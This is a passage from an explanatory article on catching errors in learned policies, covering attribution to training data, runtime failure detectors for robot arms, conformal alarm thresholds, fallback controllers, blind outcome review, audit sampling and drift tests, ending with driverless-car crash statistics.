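In another task, two-thirds of the demonstrations showed a recycling bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up first. The researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Policies trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.

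Calculating these scores for a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, plus 25 to 100 rollouts. The experiments show that the scores rank demonstrations well enough to improve a policy. Because the researchers removed many demonstrations at once, the experiments are only indirect evidence of how accurately a score predicts the effect of removing one. The scores also ignore interactions between demonstrations. If the refund model learned to pay from 50 nearly identical claims, removing any one of them would barely affect the decision, although together they determine it.

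### Attributing decisions to past trajectories

Reinforcement learning makes this comparison harder. *TREX* (2026) points out that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, so researchers usually attribute it to trajectories (recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards).

In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed grouping similar trajectories into clusters and retraining the policy once without each cluster. Roughly, their method attributes a decision to a cluster if removing that cluster changes the action but barely changes the dataset as a whole. Because the policy is retrained without the data, the method doesn't have to approximate a cluster's effect, but it can't single out one trajectory. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated the work. They retrained the policy 10 times for a small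 grid game with 60 trajectories and 8 times for a submarine video game with 717. Retraining a large robot policy that many times would take a lot of compute.

In the grid game, leaving out a cluster changed the chosen action in about 7% of states on average, so most decisions didn't depend on any single cluster. The full dataset gave the highest estimated value from the starting position in several games, as Deshmukh and colleagues had claimed. But in Q\*Bert, a policy trained without one of the clusters had a higher value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also couldn't confirm that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original experiment was too limited.

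Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments instead. For the warehouse arm, this could separate a good approach to the jar from the clumsy release that followed.

All of these methods work with a fixed set of records. If a policy collects its own data as it learns, removing an early rollout also changes how the policy acts next, and so what data it collects. For example, if the arm first tilted a carton by accident, removing that rollout might also remove hundreds of later ones in which it repeated the movement. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the influence of records only within one round of training. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates the effect over several rounds and splits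 it into an optimisation effect on the parameters and a sampling effect on the later data.

### A robot policy that replays its demonstrations

Neighbouring training cases are the best evidence when a policy works by recalling them. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a common type of robot policy, work this way. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until they form a sequence of movements. Developers often train such policies on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, using networks with over 100 million parameters.

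He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in different places. They then put the cup between those places, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, added distracting objects, and even replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. To measure how closely the policy copied a demonstration, they used the score

S = 1 − (distance from the output to the nearest demonstration) / (distance between the two nearest demonstrations)

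If the policy's movements are on average 1 cm from the nearest demonstration, and the two nearest demonstrations are 10 cm apart, S is 0.9. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. In every type of test, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its demonstrations, though not always a suitable one. Given the cat or the dog, it still produced a grasping movement from its training data.

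The researchers then built an actual lookup table. A small network finds the training image most similar to the current one, and the robot carries out the movements recorded with that training image. The table also completed the task every time under familiar conditions and took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy.

An alarm can also go off when even the best match in the table is poor. Unlike a detector trained on failures, this alarm needs only the demonstrations, but its threshold is hard to choose. With a strict threshold, one version flagged all seven unfamiliar scenes. With a looser threshold, it flagged only two and found the right movements in the other five, so at least five of the alarms under the strict threshold were unnecessary.

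This is strong evidence, but it covers only one policy, one task and 30 demonstrations. He et al. acknowledge that policies trained on much more data may behave differently. They illustrate this with a small experiment in which a network learned to generate points on the outline of a star. After training on 20 points, it reproduced only those points, but after training on 100,000 it filled in the outline.

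### Chess positions missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a policy with far more training data. They started with the more than 500 million chess positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected and removed every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the rest, then tested it on positions of the kind they had removed and on even stranger ones.

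| Positions | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

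The policy had apparently learned how a queen moves and could apply that to each queen on a board with three. A policy that could only recall whole positions would have had no match for such a board. Combining known parts in new ways is called composition.

It is harder to tell how well the network's strategy carried over. Puzzles usually have only one good move, so matching Stockfish is a fair test, and the network did almost as well on the excluded positions as on ordinary ones. A starting position has several good moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake. In full games from shuffled positions, the network's rating against Lichess players was about the same as in ordinary chess (1571 and 1550), but it dropped from third place to fifth against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings,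 so shuffling handicaps them as well as the network, whereas Stockfish searches as usual.

A policy can still make mostly legal moves when it no longer chooses well among them. In the positions with many knights and rooks, nine in ten of the policy's moves were legal, but only one in 50 was Stockfish's first choice.

### Testing whether distance predicts errors

The results for the cup policy and the chess network are compatible, since the first learned from 30 demonstrations and the second from hundreds of millions of positions. A reviewer can learn a lot from the nearest past cases if the policy recalls them. If it instead composes a response from what it learned, an unfamiliar case may be safe, and an alarm based on distance from past cases will often be wrong. An approver usually doesn't know which kind of policy they have, but can test how much that distance matters.

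The shop can take audited claims from after the model was trained, sort them by distance to the nearest training cases (or to its own older claims, if it can't see the training data), and compare the error rates of near and distant claims. If an error costs 40 euros and a review by a clerk who makes no mistakes costs 3 euros, sending the most distant tenth of claims to a clerk saves money when the model gets more than 3/40, or 7.5%, of them wrong. At an error rate of 15%, the review saves 3 euros per claim. At 3%, it loses 1.80 euros per claim, and the shop should look for a better warning sign than distance.

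Engineers can put jars between the positions used in the demonstrations and calculate S for the arm's movements. If S is nearly always close to 1, they can watch each demonstration and decide whether they would accept that movement in the warehouse. They would still have to test whether the arm picks the right movement. If S is often near 0.5, the arm is producing movements that nobody demonstrated, and engineers have to run more trials to judge them.

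## Checking an action before it is carried out

An approver can look up similar past cases to catch a doubtful action before it happens. They can also simulate the action first, add a detector that warns when an attempt is going wrong, or arrange for a simpler controller or a person to take over. The choice depends partly on how much time there is.

### How much time there is

A robot steered 50 times a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, so a check that takes half a second can't run before each command. But many robot policies return a block of movements at once, so the check only has to run before each block. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested π0, a policy that returns 50 movements at a time. The robot carries out five of them before the policy runs again. At 50 movements a second, those five take 100 milliseconds, and all 50 would take a second.

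If the computer works out the next block while the arm carries out the current one, the time left for a check is

t_check = k/f − t_policy

Here k is the number of movements the robot carries out per block, f the number per second, and t_policy the time for one run of the policy. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured a t_policy of 67 milliseconds for π0.5, a later version of π0. At 50 movements per second, blocks of five then leave 33 milliseconds for a check, and blocks of 50 leave 933 milliseconds, which is enough for the half-second check. The warehouse arm makes one movement every 200 milliseconds, which leaves 133 milliseconds for a check, while a refund can wait ten minutes.

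A longer block of actions leaves more time for the scene to change after the check. For example, a worker might reach into the bin halfway through a one-second block, when the check has already happened. A robot that uses long blocks therefore also needs a fast check that runs while it moves.

### Signals of a coming failure

A failure detector runs alongside the policy, scores the current attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, try again or call somebody.

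In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) calculate the score from the policy's activations. They noticed that when a robot was failing, its policy's last-layer activations fell in roughly the same region whatever the task. In one run, the activations entered this region after the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a very small network on successful and failed runs to recognise such activations, much as others trained probes to find Leela's future moves.

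*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that needs no failed runs. It combines two signals, one of which is how unfamiliar the camera image is. To measure this, the researchers train a network on images from successful runs to imitate the output of another network with fixed random weights. The two outputs are close for familiar images and tend to differ for unfamiliar ones.

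FIPER's other signal is disagreement between proposed actions. The policies in these tests start from random numbers, so the same image can lead to different movements. FIPER generates a batch of proposals and measures how scattered they are by their entropy, which is roughly

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of proposals that put the gripper in region i. The average distance between proposals would be a worse measure, because there may be several good ways to do a task. Suppose half of 32 proposals grip a carton from above and half from the side. They are far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the proposals are spread evenly over 16 regions, it is 4 bits, and the next movement is much less likely to be a good one. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals are high over several steps.

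Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of the policy, each with small random changes to its weights. They run the original and the copies on the same image and measure how much the five proposed actions vary. The robot always carries out the original policy's action. The idea is that these changes shouldn't matter much in situations the training data covered well.

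Liu and colleagues present a detector, ReAP, that scores both the current camera image and a prediction of what the proposed movements will lead to. They timed several detectors on the same graphics card.

| Detector | Runs needed beforehand | Time added to the policy's 67 ms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successful and failed | Less than 1 ms |
| ReAP, current image | Successful and failed | 10 ms, without waiting for the policy |
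| ReAP, predicted result | Successful and failed | 14 ms |
| FIPER, with 32 proposals | Successful only | 158 ms |
| Lee and Har | Successful to set the threshold, and some failed ones to choose the size of the weight changes | Four more runs of the policy (not timed here) |

FIPER would be too slow for the warehouse arm's 133 milliseconds, unless the arm used longer blocks or FIPER fewer proposals.

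### Which part of a failed run was the failure

Failed runs are hard to label for training a detector because they can include correct actions. In an example from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then fails to put it in the bowl. SAFE labels every moment of such a run as a failure, which teaches the detector that a good grasp is a sign of failure.

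Park and colleagues avoid this with a training penalty in two parts. The first part compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

With a margin m of 0.3 and highest scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.1, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The detector can then give the grasp a low score, as long as a later moment in the failed run gets a high one. The second part finds the moment when a failed run's score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that moment above the average before it. Liu and colleagues use a simpler target, which rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end.

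Ma and colleagues first trained their detector, FailureSpot, on automatic warning signs, such as consecutive blocks that contradict each other or movements that are unusually small or large. To get better labels, they then had people mark when the failure began in the runs where the detector was least certain. These were only 15% of the 150 runs from the training tasks, or about 22.

### A threshold with a known rate of false alarms

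Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate. The simplest version takes the following steps.

1. The warehouse records 99 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. It notes the highest score that the detector gave in each run.
3. It sorts these 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.

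If new successful runs come from the same conditions as the old ones, at most 5% of them will then raise a false alarm. When the highest score from a new successful run is added to the list, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five.

For n runs and a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

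k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lee and Har used 50 runs and α = 0.05, so k was 49. With fewer than 19 runs, k would be larger than n, and no threshold could support a rate of 5%. Ten runs, the number that Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real robots, can support a rate of 1 in 11 at best.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the warehouse might have recorded. For the set it actually has, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. Even at 5%, an arm that moves 5,000 jars a day would raise up to 250 false alarms.

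The method also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the threshold would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the detector would catch only about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee is about recognising successes. A similar guarantee for failures would need failed runs that resemble future failures, and the next failure may be of a new kind.

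If two detectors each have a threshold that limits false alarms to 5%, requiring both scores to cross their thresholds keeps the combined false alarm rate at 5% or less. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, as ReAP does, can increase the rate to as much as 10%.

### Accuracy on new tasks

For a robot that follows spoken or written instructions, the detector has to work on tasks that weren't in its training data. Gu and colleagues tested this by holding some tasks back. They measured the probability that the detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For SAFE's simpler version, this probability averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark.

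Ma and colleagues set a harder test, with three tasks for training and seven new ones for testing. On the same scale, the simpler versions of both detectors scored as follows on the new tasks.

| Policy | SAFE, whole runs | FailureSpot, whole runs | SAFE, single moments | FailureSpot, single moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.677 | 0.818 | 0.766 | 0.905 |
| π0-FAST | 0.695 | 0.826 | 0.819 | 0.858 |
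| OpenVLA | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.630 |

The better labels seem to have helped a lot with two of the policies. With OpenVLA, neither detector could tell failed runs from successful ones much better than guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest that FailureSpot did badly there because OpenVLA returns one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping blocks to compare. An approver therefore can't assume a detector that works with one policy will work with another.

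### Whether the alarm comes in time

Researchers usually report an alarm's timing as a share of the whole run. On OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues found FIPER slightly more accurate than ReAP, with a balanced accuracy of 81% compared with 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. But FIPER's alarm came later, on average 81% of the way through the run compared with 33% for ReAP, counting a missed failure as 100%.

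Neither figure shows whether the alarm would sound early enough to save a jar. In a 20-second attempt, an alarm 33% of the way through sounds after more than six seconds. That is too late if the gripper closes and cracks the jar after four seconds, but it could still save a jar that slips after ten. The warehouse should therefore measure the time between the alarm and the damage, and compare it with the time the arm needs to stop.

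Failed runs also tend to last longer, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that detectors that sum their scores over the whole run recognise failures mainly by this extra length, and therefore late. SAFE's simpler version also sums its scores, so anyone who tries it should check how well it detects failures in the first few seconds.

### When conditions change

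A detector is most useful when conditions have changed, but its threshold is also least reliable then. Lee and Har set their thresholds under normal conditions, then moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance, in 12 combinations with 500 runs each. Their method scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.814 for measuring disagreement between ordinary proposals. In the worst combination, with objects in new positions, the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs and their method scored 0.640, while the balanced accuracy of the other four methods was no better than guessing.

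No method was best in every test. Lee and Har tested a real robot arm, trained to pick up a green cup, on 50 attempts with a black one. A detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.948, and their own method scored 0.862. Methods based on disagreement can also miss an error that every copy of the policy makes. In one simulated failure, the arm put a bowl where the plate had stood in training. The disagreement-based detector raised an alarm, but it would have had no disagreement to measure if all five copies of the policy had proposed the old position.

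In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They added clutter and distracting objects to the scenes, reworded the instructions, and reran the policies to collect more data for training the detector and setting its threshold. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures on a real robot, averaged over nine alarm thresholds.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm on every run |
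|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped in both cases. But with π0, both detectors had lower F1 scores than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores well when most runs fail, so the detectors may still be useful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a detector that works in unchanged conditions will work in new ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

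### Counting the false alarms

Römer and colleagues tested several alarm rules on five tasks and deliberately made many of the tasks unfamiliar. The two right-hand columns apply the rates they found to 1,000 grasps by the warehouse arm, assuming an invented figure of 50 failures.

| Rule | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Failures caught in 1,000 grasps | False alarms in 1,000 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
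| Both signals, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 65% | 46 | 330 |
| Both signals, one conformal threshold | 59% | 87% | 30 | 120 |
| Either signal, one conformal threshold | 93% | 43% | 47 | 540 |

The first rule has the best balance, and FIPER's main results come from it, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. Under this rule, only about one alarm in eight would be real. If each false alarm stops the arm for five seconds, the warehouse loses about half an hour per 1,000 grasps and avoids at most 46 failures. That may be worthwhile for glass jars but not for cartons. The warehouse can choose the threshold by weighing false alarms against avoided failures, as the shop does for refunds.

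### Simulating the consequences

Another way to check an action is to work out what would happen next, as Klein's fire commanders did in their heads. Chess and Go programs do this by search. The policy network suggests moves, the program plays them out on an imagined board, and a value estimate rates the positions it reaches. (The value estimate that disagreed with Leela's chosen moves amounts to a search one move deep.) A common rule for choosing which move a to explore next is to take the one with the highest

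Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n_a)

For a move a, Q(a) is the average rating so far of the positions reached through it, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives it. N is the number of lines the program has tried, n_a is the number of those that began with a, and c is a constant.

For example, let c be 1.5 and let the policy give 0.9 to a quiet move and 0.06 to a winning sacrifice. The quiet move is rated 0.55, and an untried move counts as 0. The program then tries the sacrifice after 64 lines, rates the resulting positions highly and soon chooses it more often than the quiet move. If the policy had given the sacrifice only 0.001, the program would first have tried it after about 136,000 lines. Search can therefore correct a policy's mistakes, but it takes longer when the policy gives the right move a lower probability. It also depends on the ratings, and KataGo often lost to the ring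 trick even with long searches.

Chess has exact rules, but predicting the result of a robot's action requires a model of the physical world. Engineers can write a physics simulator, which needs inputs such as the weight of a closed carton, or train a world model, a network that predicts the next situation from the current one and a proposed action. ReAP contains a small world model that predicts a compact description of the future image rather than the whole image, usually ten movements ahead. The detector then scores this description as if it came from a real image.

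When Liu and colleagues gave the world model movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so its predictions depend on the proposed action. Adding the world model to the image detector gave a modest improvement. Averaged over the four simulated settings, balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, and the alarm came 41% of the way through the run instead of 49%. Adding any second detector would provide some of this earlier warning, because two thresholds give more chances to raise an alarm.

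For jars, the most important moment is just before the gripper closes. Liu and colleagues describe another system, ContactGuard, that makes its prediction at this point. The prediction takes 19 milliseconds, not counting the time the policy takes to run. The refund shop has no comparable model of its claimants.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance adds a simple, trusted controller as a safeguard for a policy that engineers don't fully trust. Before each command, a monitor compares the system's state with a fixed boundary. The policy stays in control unless its next command would take the system across that boundary. In that case the simple controller takes over, usually to slow the system down or stop it.

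Engineers have to place the boundary where the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the warehouse wants the arm to stop before it can touch a hand. If the arm moves at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration b, and the hand approaches at speed h, the arm has to start stopping at a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2b) + h·(t + v/b)

The first two terms are how far the arm travels before it stops, and the last is how far the hand moves in that time. With v = 1 metre per second, t = 0.1 seconds, b = 5 metres per second squared and h = 2 metres per second, d is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 metres. At a quarter of that speed, d is about 0.33 metres, so the simple controller could slow the arm when a hand comes near and stop it only if the hand comes closer.

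This protection doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its movements, so it also covers situations that are missing from the policy's record. It is therefore the best solution to the problem of the hand in the bin. But it needs a sensor that reliably measures the distance to a hand, separate from the policy's processing of the camera image. It also prevents only the harms that somebody has written into the boundary, so it wouldn't stop an arm from gently packing the wrong jar.

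The system also needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot arm can usually stop, though stopping may be unsafe while it holds a jar above someone's foot. Sepsis treatment has no equivalent, because withholding treatment can be as dangerous as giving the wrong dose. The shop's safe action is to wait. If it normally pays about 10,000 euros a day, its program could send all further claims to clerks once the day's payments reach 15,000. This would limit the damage from a trick that spreads quickly, even if the model never detects anything unusual.

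### Passing on doubtful cases

A slower model or a person can decide the cases about which the policy is unsure. This helps only if the reviewer does better on those particular cases. If the policy is wrong on a share e of them, an error costs L, and a reviewer who charges c is wrong on a share r, the saving per case is

e·L − (c + r·L)

If a model is wrong on 15% of a shop's doubtful refund claims and each error costs 40 euros, its errors cost an average of 6 euros per claim. Having a clerk check these claims for 3 euros each saves the shop 60 cents per claim if the clerk is wrong on 6% of them, but loses it a euro per claim if the clerk is wrong on 10%. A second model that reasons in writing, costs 5 cents per claim and is wrong on 9% would save 2.35 euros per claim, so the shop should try that model before hiring more clerks. The shop has to measure these error rates on the doubtful claims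 themselves, because a clerk who is excellent overall may be no better than the first model when the photo is blurred.

Conformal prediction can limit how many honest customers have to wait. The shop takes 99 audited valid claims and finds the fifth-lowest probability the model gave them. If it sends every claim below that probability to a clerk, at most 5% of new valid claims will go to the clerk, as long as they resemble the old ones. The shop still doesn't know how many false claims will be above that probability.

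The reviewer never sees claims on which the model is confident and wrong. Han and colleagues' exploratory result suggests that disagreement between several fast models may reveal some of these errors. A person can help the robot only if its arm can wait safely for the several seconds it takes to look at the screen. Someone who gets seven false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing alarms without looking.

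### Choosing a check and testing it

| Check | Time needed | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detector | From under 1 to about 160 ms | Attempts that resemble past failures or differ from past successes | Confident mistakes in familiar-looking scenes | A few seconds' pause |
| Simulation | About 14 ms for a small world model, seconds or more for a long search | Bad results that the model can predict | Anything the model gets wrong, such as a carton's weight | A good action replaced by a worse one |
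| Simple controller at a boundary | Very little beyond the sensor's own delay | Every crossing that the sensor detects in time | Harms outside the written rule | A stop, and less work done |
| Slower model or person | Seconds for a model, minutes or hours for a person | Errors the reviewer wouldn't make | Confident errors, and errors the reviewer shares | The price of a review, and a wait |

The warehouse needs the boundary wherever people can reach the arm, and can add a detector if broken jars cost more than the pauses. The shop needs a payment limit and a reviewer for doubtful claims, and has little use for a detector that works in milliseconds.

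A check that predicts failures well on recorded runs may still prevent few of them. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms on their real robot without letting them affect its movements, Lee and Har analysed theirs afterwards, and Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work. The warehouse can test whether its check prevents drops by using unbreakable jars and letting a random half of the alarms stop the arm while ignoring the rest. If 40% of the ignored alarms are followed by a dropped jar, but only 10% of those that stopped the arm are, the check prevents about three drops for every ten stops. If the two rates are about the same, the alarms are coming too late or the arm is repeating its mistake after each pause.

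## Reviewing actions after they are taken

Some bad actions will get past every check, and the shop or warehouse may later learn what they led to. Knowing the outcome helps reviewers, but it can also lead them to condemn a sound decision that was unlucky or overlook a poor one that happened to work.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose the shop should pay a claim if the probability that it is valid is above 0.9, and it looks back at 1,000 payments. For 900 of them the true probability was 0.95, so paying was right. For the other 100 it was 0.6, which the policy had overestimated. About 45 of the 900 claims and 40 of the 100 will turn out to be invalid. If the shop reviews only these 85 failures, more than half of the decisions it reviews will have been sound, and it will miss the 60 poor decisions that turned out well.

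The outcome still gives some evidence about the quality of the decision. One in ten of all payments was a poor decision, compared with nearly half of those that went wrong. A failed payment is therefore worth examining, but the failure alone is not enough to conclude that the policy was at fault.

People tend to give outcomes too much weight when they judge decisions. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient either recovered or died. The students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the outcome was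 good. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the bias again, even though each person this time saw only one outcome and so couldn't compare outcomes.

Reviewers who know how an action turned out may judge it by its result (outcome bias) and may also think the result was predictable (hindsight bias). Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases affect judgments independently, so reminding reviewers of the original odds may not be enough. It is safer to hide the outcome until they have given their verdict.

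### What reviews do for human teams

In an after-action review, or debrief, people go over what they have just done to do it better next time. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US health agency AHRQ, recommends accurately recounting the key events, analyzing why they happened, and discussing what to change and what to repeat.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefing raised performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer past about 75% of those who had no debrief. Later research covering 61 studies put the average at 0.79, but the results varied so widely that some debriefs probably did not improve performance.

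These figures don't apply to a learned policy. A nurse who attends a debrief can act differently the next day, but a refund model with fixed weights will treat the next claim as before. The review helps only if somebody then changes the model, the code around it or the cases it receives.

### Reviewing a single action

The reviewers first need to reproduce the action from the shop's log of inputs, program versions and probabilities. For the robot arm, they also need whatever the policy carried over from earlier images and any random numbers it started from. They run the stored version on the stored input, and if the action differs from the original, the log is probably missing something. A shop that rents its model should ask how long the vendor keeps old versions available, because it can't rerun a deleted one.

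At least two people then judge the case without knowing how it ended. They see only what the policy could have seen, and before they learn what it did, they write down what they would have done. If every case they get is a failure, they will soon guess that each one ended badly, so the shop should mix in similar cases that ended well. For the arm, the video should stop just before the gripper closes.

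Next, the reviewers change one part of the input at a time and run the policy again. Suppose the shop paid a claim for a refurbished phone with a cracked screen and later found that the claimant had copied the photo from a website. The program pays when the probability is above 0.9, a figure invented for this example, and otherwise sends the claim to a clerk.

| Change to the claim | Probability that it is valid | Action |
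|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | Pay |
| Photo of an undamaged phone | 0.92 | Pay |
| "Refurbished" replaced with "new" | 0.94 | Pay |
| Customer for one week instead of six years | 0.58 | Pass to a clerk |

The policy paid because of the customer's history and hardly used the photo, so a better detector of copied photos would not have changed its decision. The reviewers could not have relied on the policy's own explanation to learn this, even if it had given one. They can also trace the action to the training data to find where the policy learned to favor long-standing customers.

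Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same decision. If the message describes a crack and the photo shows it, removing either one may not change the decision, so the reviewers should also remove both. They should then make the same change to 50 other claims from long-standing customers, because a single case may not be typical. If the arm's policy starts from random numbers, they can run it 20 times on the image that preceded an accident. If it proposes the same bad grip six times, the policy makes that mistake often on that image.

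The reviewers learn the outcome only after they have judged the payment. If they judged it sound, the shop may need better information, such as the phone's serial number, rather than a different policy. If they judged it poor, the shop has something to fix even if the claim turned out to be valid.

### Auditing the record

A review of failures covers only the cases that somebody noticed. To estimate how often the policy is wrong, reviewers have to draw cases at random, including those in which nothing seemed to happen. For example, a warehouse's robot arm may have left a jar in the bin because it didn't recognise the jar, or kept moving while a worker pulled a hand away just in time. Neither case shows up in a list of accidents, but the warehouse can catch some of them by watching randomly chosen minutes of video.

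The shop should also audit refused claims, for which the outcome is usually missing, by asking some of the customers for more evidence or for the item itself. Suppose it pays 8,000 claims a month and refuses 1,600, and audits 200 of each. It finds 4 wrong payments and 12 wrong refusals. Dividing 16 errors by 400 audits would give 4%, but refused claims are overrepresented in the sample. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

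error rate = Σ_h (N_h/N) · (errors_h/n_h)

where N_h is the number of claims in group h, n_h the number audited and N the total. This gives 0.833 × 2% + 0.167 × 6%, or about 2.7%.

### Noticing a change

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how well the policy does, for instance because customers have learned a new trick. The number of audits needed to notice it depends on the size of the change. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, the shop needs about

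n = (z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, z_α is 1.645, and with an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, z_β is 0.842. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives

n = (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196)² / 0.02² ≈ 390

The shop audits 390 randomly chosen decisions and raises an alarm if it finds 13 or more errors. At an error rate of 2%, it would expect about 8. If each audit costs 3 euros, the check costs 1,170 euros. A rise from 2% to 4% would add 200 errors a month on 10,000 claims, costing 8,000 euros at 40 euros each. Smaller rises, and rises in rarer errors, take many more audits to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400, and a rise from 0.02% to 0.04% takes about 40,000.

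If the shop repeats this test every month for a year and nothing changes, it still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). It also has to wait until the end of the month even if the policy fails badly in the first week. A sequential test avoids both problems because its design allows for checking after every audit. A common one is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The shop keeps a running score S, updated after each audited decision:

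S_new = max(0, S_old + x)

Here x is ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 for an error and ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021 for a correct decision. Each x measures how much better a 4% error rate explains the result than a 2% rate does. The score can't fall below zero, so a year with few errors can't offset a later month with many.

Suppose the shop raises the alarm when S reaches 4, which takes at least six errors. If the error rate stays at 2%, the shop gets a false alarm about once every 10,000 audits, which is a little over two years at 390 audits a month. If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm takes about 400 audits on average, no fewer than before. But if the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm takes only about 80 audits. The shop should keep separate scores for paid and refused claims, since one kind of error can rise while the other falls.

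A change in how people record errors can look like drift. Until June 2025, American companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact between a driverless car and something else. The rule then set a minimum level of damage, closer to the one for human drivers. Anyone who only counted reports would have thought the cars had suddenly become safer.

### The accident record of driverless cars

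Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash and mileage data. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance there, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. It used crashes from mid-2021 to 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had reported many trivial incidents, so the three researchers read each description and kept an incident only if at least two of them agreed that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept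 doubtful cases, but only 22% of the 736 incidents qualified. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The table shows Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, with 95% intervals. A value of 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The intervals in the middle column follow from Waymo's counts if we treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police, to 2024 |
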